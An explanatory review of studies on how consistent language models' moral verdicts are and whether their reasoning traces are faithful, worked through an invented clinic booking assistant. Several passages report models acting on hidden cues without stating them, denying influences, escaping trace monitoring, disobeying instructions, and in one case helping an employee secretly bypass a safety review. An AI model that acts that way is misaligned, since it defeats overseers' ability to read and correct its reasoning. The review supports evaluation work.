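*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a paraphrase-checking procedure that the clinic could copy. One model rewrote each of 285 questions, with instructions to keep every number, physical fact and option, and the order of the options. Two other models then independently judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English, and changed the wording substantially. The last check matters because a paraphrase that changes only two words is a weak test. The comparison of answers used 262 matched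 pairs.

Choosing a reliable wording in advance seems difficult. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested four paraphrases of the prompts that tell a model how to grade. Agreement between the grades was low, and none of the surface features examined, such as giving the model a role or specifying the output, consistently improved it. Human annotators rated how equivalent the prompts were at 76 out of 100 on average, so small differences in meaning may explain some of the disagreement. The clinic should try several wordings instead of trusting one that looks clear.

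A rewording can also preserve the direction of an instruction's effect but change its size. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents a statement of values favouring openness, then recast it as moral rules, as outcomes to pursue, and as virtues of character. On a programming benchmark, agents given any of the three rewrites scored higher on average than agents given no values, but lower than agents given the original. The drop was significant for the rules and the outcomes. All the rewrites were longer than the original, so length may have contributed.

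When the assigned weighting is a number, the assistant fails if rewording changes the size of its revealed weight, even if the weight still favours the same value. Suppose the invented assistant's revealed weight on fairness is 0.70 under one phrasing and 0.58 under another. Both weights favour fairness, but Ana gets the slot over Ben only if the weight is above 0.6, so she gets it under the first phrasing and loses it under the second. The clinic should re-estimate the revealed weight for each wording, as well as counting flips.

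### Retelling the case

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) to decide whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. They then edited each dilemma in 11 ways.

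| Edits | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Calling the narrator "the main person" | 24.3% |
| None (three identical runs) | | 8.3% |

Surface edits may have had a small effect, even though their flip rate is below the repeat-run rate of 8.3 percent. The repeat-run rate counts a dilemma if any of three identical runs differed, while the flip rate compares one new run with the majority verdict of three. One run has fewer chances to differ, so a comparable baseline would be lower than 8.3 percent. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate for surface edits was 7.3 percent, higher than even the repeat-run rate of 3.9 percent.

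The point-of-view result is harder to interpret. Models chose among the forum's own verdicts, such as "You're the Asshole", for the original posts, but among plainer labels, such as "Main_At_Fault", for the retold versions. The 24.3 percent therefore reflects the change in answer format as well as the change in narration. The researchers also concede that a new point of view can alter what a story implies about intentions and social distance, which may matter morally.

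Persuasion edits are not strictly invariance tests, because the opinion of everyone the narrator spoke to is some evidence of who was at fault. Reported criticism from others raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Self-defence by the narrator also increased blame. In one dilemma, a man questions his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was at fault, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

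Flips were most common in close cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0 percent of the time, while verdicts against the other party flipped only 8.9 percent of the time. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases, and the clinic can compare two rates only if they come from the same cases, or at least from cases equally close to their tipping points.

Rewriting a whole scenario has produced much larger effects than adding a sentence. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each of three simulated jobs and ran every version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. In one job, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing alone moved the rate of a given choice by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario at one or more severity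 levels. Sampling error on 100 runs is about 5 points at most, which is too small to explain gaps of that size.

Their stability score subtracts sampling noise before measuring the effect of wording. Suppose five paraphrases of one invented case lead the assistant to book Ana in 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of runs, with 100 runs per paraphrase. The variance of these rates is 0.025. Sampling alone would produce about 0.7 × 0.3/100 = 0.0021, which leaves 0.0229. The largest possible variance for five rates is 0.30, and the score is one minus the square root of 0.0229/0.30, or about 0.72. An assistant unaffected by wording would score close to 1 even if its bookings varied widely from run to run.

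Libert and colleagues also changed one thing at a time in an older scenario about insider trading. In the four models that broke the rule at least once, rewording sentences had a strong effect, while changing the names of the manager or the traded stock had a weak to moderate effect. Effects tended to grow with the amount of text changed, which may be why van Nuenen and Sachdeva's small edits did so little. Llama 3.3's rate of illegal trading ranged from 0 to 88.7 percent depending on the company's name, which might suggest something about the company's character but hardly enough to justify that range.

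### Telling the case through a value

A retelling can keep the facts and still favour one value. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded scenarios to reflect one of Schwartz's values without naming it. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a post unsafe for people" for benevolence and "a contested idea raising an open debate" for self-direction. Each retelling favoured the option that the model had originally rejected.

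The study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and took the majority of ten answers for each version, which removes much of the random variation. The retellings flipped 36.3 to 47.2 percent of decisions, depending on the model, while ordinary paraphrases flipped 18.0 to 21.5 percent. Because rewording alone causes some flips, only about half of those in the retellings seem to come from the value in the narration.

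Some of the changed decisions may come from altered facts. A judge model rated the retellings 4.44 out of 5 for preserving the facts, and human raters gave a similar score. But one retelling that got top marks on every criterion leaves out a relevant fact. The case is about sacrificing a child to prevent the end of civilisation, and the original mentions the harm to the child's family, whom the retelling omits. The phrase "a contested idea" also omits the claim that the post is harmful. A careful reader could defend changing the decision in both cases.

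This test suits an assigned weighting because it sets the clinic's values against the narrator's. A receptionist might write that Ana's brief visit "would leave the doctor sitting idle for most of the slot", or that Ana "has been waiting patiently for 24 days while others were seen". If both notes also give the waiting times and visit lengths, the model should make the same booking at 70:30 from either one. If the bookings differ, whoever writes the notes has some control over the weights.

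An instruction may make flips less common. When Hwang and colleagues added a system prompt telling the models to let their core values guide them, flips from the value-laden retellings fell from 39.9 to 32.7 percent for Llama, from 47.2 to 37.5 percent for Qwen and from 36.3 to 34.6 percent for Mistral. That prompt named no particular values. An explicit 70:30 weighting with definitions might work better because it specifies which facts count.

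### Changing the question

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left the dilemmas alone and changed how they asked for a verdict. They requested the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt, or sent only the dilemma and let the model respond freely. On unedited dilemmas, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8 percent of verdicts and moving the instructions changed 22.5 percent. The second figure ranged from 11 percent for Claude to 39 percent for GPT-4.1, so an evaluator who tests the clinic's instruction in an ordinary message may learn little about how it works in the system prompt.

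Prompts that required one of the fixed verdicts agreed with each other 67.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. *Kappa* corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 28 percent, which is how often the verdicts from two prompts would match if each prompt produced every verdict at its actual rate but without regard to the dilemma. A kappa of 0.55 means that the actual agreement was 55 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

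Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. Two people checked whether the edits to 100 dilemmas were sound and agreed on 94 of them, yet their kappa was −0.02. One had judged 99 of the edits sound and the other 95, so they would have reached 94 percent agreement by chance. If the invented assistant books the longer-waiting patient almost every time, the clinic will have the same problem and should report the raw agreement too.

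The researchers conclude that the way of asking matters more than any edit to the story, but their evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. The sample for these tests had equal numbers of four verdicts, so half of it came from the two that flip easily, in which both parties or neither were at fault. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these rarely flipped. The free-form prompt changed 55 percent of verdicts, but another model had to infer each verdict from the text, and in a check of 59 responses it agreed with human raters only about half the time.

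Asking for reasons first also changes more than the wording, because it lets the model work through the problem before answering. In the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, some models followed the assigned ratio only when they could reason. If an assistant books correctly only after reasoning, the clinic can avoid that limitation by asking for reasons first. Making Ben option A gives the assistant no extra chance to reason, so it shouldn't change the booking.

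A question can also presuppose its answer. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) built *VAL-Bench* from 114,745 pairs of prompts about controversies described on Wikipedia. One prompt might tell the tested model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other to explain why it believes that they are a necessary part of economic development. A judge model rates how far the two responses agree, from −2 to 2. A pair scores 0 if the tested model refuses one prompt and 2 if it refuses both. The consistency score is the average pair score, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

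Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score, 68.8. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3, GPT-5 26.4 and GPT-4.1 22.8. The practical maximum is probably nearer 82 than 100, because the judge gave 82 to pairs written to be consistent. Haiku refused both prompts in 15 percent of pairs and one prompt in another 30 percent. Under the scoring formula, these refusals contribute about 30 points to its score, but they don't explain its lead, because the remaining pairs average about 71. Answers that cited a lack of information may have raised its score more, because the judge scored them like any other response.

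A low score may also have an innocent explanation. A prompt that begins "Explain why you believe" is close to a request for an essay, so a model that writes a good essay for each side may be following instructions. The clinic test can avoid this problem by asking "Why should Ana get this slot?" in one run and "Why should Ben get it?" in another, and requiring the assistant to book one of them each time. At 70:30, both runs should end with a booking for Ana.

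### Stable features and unstable verdicts

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short moral cases. They varied the cases by adding an unrelated emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat beforehand. Eight recent models listed the morally relevant features of each version.

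The researchers compared the lists with a program that turns each text into a series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other list and averaged the similarities. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means identical. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The irrelevant material often changed how many features a model listed, but it apparently didn't change what they were about.

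The contrast with the other studies may arise because measuring features is different from measuring verdicts. The invented assistant could list "Ana has waited longer" and "Ben's visit fills the slot" every time and still alternate between booking Ana and booking Ben, because the booking depends on how it weighs the two considerations. Ana leads Ben by only 6.5 to 5.5, so a slight change in the weights reverses the booking without changing the list. Chandak and colleagues found that models frequently acknowledged values on both sides of a clinical dilemma but then recommended the same option almost every time, so a list of considerations is a poor guide to the decision.

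The measure is also lenient. A list only has to resemble its counterpart more than it resembles a list about an unrelated case, and a list that has lost an important feature could easily do that. To tell whether 0.83 means "unchanged", an evaluator would need a repeat-run baseline, which here would be the similarity between two sets of answers to the same unedited case.

But the edits also differed, which may matter as much. MORPH-1K surrounds a case with clutter or adds details to it, while Libert and colleagues rewrote entire scenarios. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the most similar edit added one irrelevant sentence and flipped 8.1 percent of verdicts, so verdicts were also fairly stable under comparable edits. The MORPH-1K models were also newer than van Nuenen and Sachdeva's and ran at high reasoning effort. Separating these explanations requires collecting features and verdicts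 from the same models on the same edited cases. The clinic could do this with only two queries per case, one asking for the relevant facts and the other for the booking.

### Consistent for the wrong reason

An assistant that follows the clinic's weights will pass invariance tests, but many assistants that don't follow the weights will pass too. Kilov and colleagues likewise note that a model giving generic, template-like answers would get a perfect score on their own measure. The invented assistants below never change a booking when the clinic rewords the case.

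| Invented assistant | Original case at 70:30 | Case reworded | Ana's wait cut to 18 days | Weights swapped to 30:70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | Ana | Ana | Ben | Ben |
| Always books the longer-waiting patient | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Ignores the instruction and fills the slot | Ben | Ben | Ben | Ben |

Only the last two columns, which are directional tests, identify the assistant that uses its instruction.

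Real models can be rigid in the same way. In another of Libert and colleagues' scenarios, a customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policy, and the agent is instructed to link to the policy rather than quote it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details nearly every time, at every level of sensitivity. It often still did so after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. GPT-5.4 handled all such clear-cut versions correctly, but its choices in the ambiguous versions were unstable.

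Their test of whether choices move steadily as the stakes rise would have missed the rigid behaviour, because a model passes even if its choice never changes. This is reasonable when nobody has specified what the model should value. But an assigned weighting implies that the booking will change at a particular point, so a model that keeps the same booking beyond that point should fail.

Training can improve consistency without improving judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about moral questions using rewards it generated itself. Reversing the order of the options changed 14.3 percent of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6 percent afterwards. But it sided with the person telling the story at about the same rate as before (44.0 percent against 45.3) and accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

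An effect can persist across every rewording and still run opposite to the stated preference. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested a sentence in which the user states a preference for saving one group of patients, in its original form and ten rewordings. Without the sentence, GPT-5.2 chose the young in 57 percent of trials. When the user preferred the young, this rose to between 79 and 94 percent, depending on the wording. When the user preferred the old, it also rose, to between 63 and 78 percent. An evaluator who had tested only the preference for the young would have concluded that the model responds to the user's preference and that this response is robust to rewording.

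The clinic should therefore report each invariance score next to a directional score from the same cases, using edits of similar length. Suppose that, after allowing for variation between repeat runs, rewording changes the invented assistant's chance of booking Ana by 4 points on average, and cutting her wait by six days changes it by 33. In that case, the assistant is responding mainly to the facts. If rewording changed the chance by 30 points, the 33-point change would be weak evidence that the assistant had used her wait, because almost any edit to the text would have had a similar effect.

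## Comparing the written reasoning with what moved the answer

An evaluator who has varied the facts and the wording knows which edits change the invented assistant's bookings. The assistant also explains each booking in its reasoning trace, and the clinic could skip a lot of testing if it could rely on those explanations. That depends on the trace's *faithfulness*, the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what caused its answer.

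### Why naming the value proves little

Suppose the assistant writes, "Fairness counts for 70 percent and Ana has waited longer, so Ana gets the slot." An assistant that weighs the facts could write this, but so could one that always books the longer-waiting patient or one that reacted to the word "fair" in Ana's message. The sentence repeats the system prompt and adds one fact from the case. It omits the 18 extra minutes that Ben's visit would fill, so it doesn't show that the assistant weighed one value against the other.

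A trace that includes the arithmetic for the totals, 6.5 for Ana and 5.5 for Ben, is better evidence because a reader can check it. The assistant might still have chosen Ana first and done the arithmetic afterwards, and we can only test for that by editing the trace.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on those steps, the trace must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. Barez and colleagues are less strict about soundness, since a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately. Disclosure is the hardest condition to check by reading, because a reader can't see what the trace leaves out. Even so, of 1,000 recent papers that Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify, 217 based a method or a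 safety argument on the assumption that the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

Reading a trace for contradictions catches only some problems. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examined 500 traces in which a model had given in to a misleading nudge, such as a remark that most people approve of something. In about 35 percent of the traces on factual questions, the model reasoned to the right conclusion but gave a different answer, which a careful reader would notice. In about 82 percent of the traces on moral questions, the model took the nudge as a premise, so its answer followed from its reasoning and a reader would find no contradiction.

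In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash read reasoning traces from a smaller model, Gemma 27B, up to just before the decision and predicted whether Gemma would recommend honesty or deception. It was right about 97 percent of the traces that ended in honesty and 53 percent of those that ended in deception. The traces did carry information about the decision, although the paper describes the second figure as no better than chance. Random guessing would have predicted deception equally often for both groups, whereas Gemini predicted it for only about 3 percent of the honest traces. Still, Gemini predicted honesty for almost half of the traces that led to deception.

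### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers first documented the problem by planting an influence and checking whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Barez and colleagues describe two well-known studies of this kind. Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer in the prompts of models that reason before answering. When the models used the suggestion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent.

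Models may also identify an influence and deny that it affected them. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, the audit that found GPT-5.2 favouring the young even when the user preferred the old, researchers followed up a choice by asking the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and, if so, whether it had worked. Where a cue had significantly moved choices in the direction opposite to the one it encouraged, models identified the cue but denied any effect 78 percent of the time. Some of these denials may be correct, because if a cue raises the frequency of a choice from 57 to 70 percent, the model would have made most of those choices anyway. In 92 percent of its few such cases on one task, DeepSeek instead reported that the cue had affected its choice.

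Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested newer models with an evaluation called FACE-Eval. They gave 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, questions on which people might take either of two sides, along with evidence of which side the user prefers. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool return, the text that a model receives when it looks something up. It was either a summary that stated the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. Each summary or piece of raw material was worded identically in the user's message and the tool return.

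In one case, a user in Ohio asks what arguments to raise at a town hall about resettling 200 Afghan refugees, but doesn't say whether they support the plan. A lookup returns the user's old messages asking about volunteering with refugees. GPT-OSS-120B never mentions those messages in its trace, where it writes that it should be "balanced". It then produces a one-sided guide to arguing for the plan.

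The main measure is *unverbalised adoption*, the share of answers that follow the user's preference without the trace stating a decision to do so:

unverbalised adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalised commitment rate)

The cue-following rate is the share of answers that take the user's preferred side. The verbalised commitment rate is the share of those answers whose trace includes a stated intention to tailor the answer. Mentioning the preference isn't enough on its own. If half of a model's answers take the preferred side and 60 percent of those have such a statement in their trace, the other 40 percent are unverbalised adoption, which makes up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of all answers.

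Across the models, between 43 and 58 percent of answers followed the preference, depending on where and how it appeared. All 15 models stated their decision less often when the preference came from a lookup than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer it. They followed the preference without stating that decision 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came from a lookup. When the lookup returned raw material, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling each did this in about 25 percent of cases at the lower of their two reasoning settings.

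Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each piece of relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, but this did not reliably help. The difference in unverbalised adoption between lookups and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In the three Qwen models, it narrowed mainly because unverbalised adoption of preferences in the user's message rose. More reasoning lowered unverbalised adoption in both GPT-OSS models but made little difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

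They also measured how much a trace helps someone trying to detect tailored answers. A monitoring model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored between 0.71 and 0.73 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when it saw the whole exchange, including the trace. The trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the score when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a lookup.

These figures are somewhat uncertain, partly because an AI judge decided what each trace stated. A second judge found more statements of intent in every model, though it confirmed the main differences. An answer can also match a preference by coincidence. To reduce this problem, the researchers counted only cases in which the same model took no firm side without the cue, but a model whose answers vary from run to run could still pass that filter. The tasks may also have required little written reasoning,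 which would make the traces less likely to include everything that mattered.

None of the cues was an assigned value, and none appeared in the system prompt, so the rates don't carry over to the invented clinic's 70:30 instruction. The clinic has more reason to worry about influences that compete with its instruction. If the assistant reads in Ben's patient record that he is a friend of the doctor, it may favour him and still write only about waiting times. The clinic can test this by adding the remark to half of otherwise identical records, then comparing the bookings and the written reasoning.

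### Comparing effects with citations

Planted cues reveal only the influences that the evaluator thought to plant. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead compare the effect of every main fact in a case with how often the model cites it. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74 percent of the time and cited age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. It never mentioned gender.

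A helper model lists the concepts in the case, such as the candidates' ages, and then writes new versions of the case that each change or remove one concept. The researchers collect many answers to each version from the tested model and measure how much each edit changes them. They then count how often the tested model's explanations present each concept as a reason, and correlate these rates with the measured effects. A high correlation means that the explanations mostly cite the concepts that change the answers.

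For a choice between two patients, if *p* is the chance of booking Ana before an edit and *q* is the chance afterwards, the effect is:

effect = *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the edit changes nothing. If a concept has several alternative values, the effect is the average over them.

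The table applies this to two invented assistants at the clinic. In the original case, Ana and Ben have the same waits and visit lengths as before. Ana is new to the clinic and uses the word "fair", while Ben is a returning patient and doesn't use it. Each edit swaps one of these facts between the two patients. Before any edit, both assistants book Ana 73 percent of the time.

| Fact swapped | Explanations citing it (both assistants) | Assistant that follows the weights: books Ana after the swap | Effect | Assistant swayed by the word "fair": books Ana after the swap | Effect |
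|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting times | 95% | 1% | 1.24 | 63% | 0.02 |
| Visit lengths | 60% | 99% | 0.27 | 83% | 0.03 |
| Use of the word "fair" | 2% | 73% | 0 | 30% | 0.40 |
| New or returning patient | 5% | 73% | 0 | 73% | 0 |

The two assistants cite the same facts equally often, so readers couldn't tell them apart by their explanations. The correlation between how much a fact affects the answer and how often it is cited is about 0.9 for the assistant that follows the weights and about −0.5 for the other. The table also shows that the second assistant's answers depend on the word "fair", which its explanations hardly ever mention.

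A correlation over four facts is very imprecise, so Matton and colleagues estimated faithfulness jointly across 30 questions per task, using a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The ranking of these models, all of them now old, is uncertain because the intervals are wide. GPT-4o's medical score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65.

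The individual cases are more informative than the scores. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never cited it. They almost always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Another question described a rich man and a poor man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The GPT models nearly always declined to choose, saying the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, the same models often picked the man who had asked for help, though the situation was just as ambiguous. Safety training had probably taught the models to avoid such judgments about rich and poor people, but their explanations did not mention this.

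The clinic would also need to measure the direction of each effect, because the divergence measures only its size. An assistant that cites waiting times but books whoever has waited less could score just as well as one that books correctly. A high score also doesn't mean the assistant follows its instruction, since it can use the wrong weights and report them accurately.

The method can also miss a cause that nobody put on the list. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe CHIVE, a system that automates the search for such causes. It looks through a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then has an investigating model try 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake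 in 1 of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the investigator traced this to a line in the system prompt telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An instruction about values can therefore have effects its author did not intend. The clinic could use a similar search on bookings that its formula for the weights fails to predict.

### Principled language and actual choices

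An explanation can also sound thoughtful because the model has learned a style. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined this using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage theory of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at the lowest stages, from social expectations and rules in the middle, and from abstract principles at the top. Thirteen models responded to six well-known dilemmas, and another model assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

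The judge placed 86 percent of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent for typical adults, half of whom are at stage four. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern *moral ventriloquism*. In their view, training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it.

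The comparison with humans doesn't support that conclusion well. Kohlberg's stages describe how people mature from childhood, and there is no obvious reason a language model should go through them or end up with the same mix as human adults. A model trained on philosophical writing might use principled language whether or not the principles affected its choices. The researchers concede that their argument may be circular, because alignment training rewards much the same language that Kohlberg's top stages describe.

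The claim that models reason almost identically across dilemmas is also too strong, because the researchers compared stage labels, not arguments. A model's answers could cite the right to life in one dilemma and the duty to keep promises in another, and still get the same label. The researchers measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, which was above 0.90. This shows whether models keep their positions relative to one another from dilemma to dilemma, so it would stay just as high if every model dropped two stages on the same dilemma. The small differences between the dilemmas' average stages are better evidence of uniformity, but only of uniformity in the kind of language the models use.

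Comparing the models' reasoning with their choices gives more direct evidence on whether their explanations are unrelated to what they do. The association was strong (Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one), and most models' choices broadly fitted their justifications. The exceptions were mainly mid-sized models, including GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave top-stage justifications for choices that the researchers considered typical of stages three and four.

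Even these mismatches are hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. A person at any stage can argue for or against stealing it, so a principled argument for an ordinary choice isn't necessarily a contradiction.

An assigned weighting implies a particular choice, which makes a mismatch much easier to identify. Kasat and colleagues suggest testing models on dilemmas where the more impressive-sounding response goes with the wrong action. The invented case of Carla and Dev works this way, because "fairness comes first here, so Carla" sounds admirable, but the slot should go to Dev under the 70:30 weighting.

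### Reasons given before and after the answer

The clinic can ask for the assistant's reasons before or after the booking, and the order may affect both the reasons and the booking. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), using 640 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model decides whom to save. Consequentialist reasons concern outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. Deontological reasons concern duties and rules, such as treating everyone equally. A judge model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight of each kind, and the researchers scored the balance from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist).

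The average was 0.052 when models reasoned first and 0.230 when they decided first and then explained. The order also changed their decisions, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that models decide in one way and justify themselves in another. When the groups differed in size, the researchers scored models' choices from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger). Models scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first.

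The later explanations appealed more to outcomes even though the choices saved fewer people. This is possible because outcome-based reasons include a person's remaining years of life and future contribution to society, which can favour one doctor over five criminals. But the shift in reasons may partly reflect the shift in choices, because different choices call for different reasons. A better comparison would include only the scenarios in which a model made the same choice in both orders.

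Samway and colleagues also found that models' reasons correlated more strongly with their choices when the models gave the reasons before choosing. They suggest that reasoning written before a decision is more faithful than an explanation written afterwards, but note that they can't establish causation. Because the correlation is across models, it shows that models which cite the number of lives more often also tend to save more people, but not that citing it changed any particular decision.

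Freedman and Toni found that thinking first also affected how well the attributes that models named matched those in their fitted formulas. The match improved on all three topics for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. It got worse on all three for Ministral-3-14B, possibly because its thinking version is a separately trained model.

If the clinic plans to read the assistant's reasons, it should ask for them before the assistant makes the booking. It should also estimate the revealed weight from bookings made that way, because an assistant that books first and explains later may be using different weights.

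### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An explanation can omit some causes and still tell a reader a lot about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar cases. They took cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Five other models saw one case and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to a second case that differed in at most two features. They made each prediction both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

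gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent.

Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Reasoning traces gave similar results to explanations written for users. A gain of 100 percent was impossible because the models' answers varied from run to run. The researchers estimated that the highest possible gain for Qwen3-32B was 77.8 percent, and its actual gain was 35.6 percent.

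These results fit the findings about hidden cues. An explanation fails a planted-cue test if it omits that one influence, but in a prediction test it earns credit for any useful information it contains. A model could correctly explain how it uses cholesterol and chest pain without mentioning that it followed a hint. Results from planted cues may also transfer poorly to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

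About 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, although its stated principle implied that it would let the car continue straight into the women.

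Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes. The low figure matters to the clinic because it wants to know how its assistant trades one value against another. But the clinic's cases also resemble the medical ones, since they consist of a few stated facts, so its gain could fall anywhere between those two figures.

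The researchers also tested whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that an outsider couldn't work out. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations, depending on the family, which supports some self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations still produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

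The invented clinic can run the same test, provided the predictor sees the system prompt in both conditions. Otherwise, an explanation could help merely by repeating the weights. Suppose the assistant has booked Ana over Ben, and the predictor must say whether it will book Carla or Dev. A predictor given the explanation "Ana has waited longer, and fairness comes first" would probably choose Carla, while one given "Ana's 12 extra days are worth 28 filled minutes, and booking her loses only 18" would probably choose Dev. If the assistant books Dev, the second explanation has helped the predictor and the first has misled it. The clinic should repeat this over many pairs, with tipping points on both sides of 0.7, so that a predictor can't succeed by always choosing the patient who has waited longer.

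## Editing the reasoning to see whether the answer follows

An explanation can help someone predict the invented assistant's bookings even if the explanation played no part in producing them. An evaluator can test whether a written step matters by changing it and seeing whether the booking changes too. A step in a reasoning trace is a *load-bearing step* if changing it changes the final answer.

### Altering one step

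Suppose the invented assistant, working under the 70:30 instruction, writes this trace:

1. Ana scores 8 for fairness and Ben scores 4.
2. Ana scores 3 for efficiency and Ben scores 9.
3. Fairness counts for more here, 70 against 30.
4. Ana's total is 6.5 and Ben's is 5.5.
5. Ana gets the slot.

The evaluator replaces step 3 with "Efficiency counts for more here, 70 against 30", deletes everything after it so that the old step 4 doesn't reveal the original answer, and lets the assistant continue. If the assistant uses the edited step, it will book Ben, who wins 7.5 to 4.5 under the new weighting.

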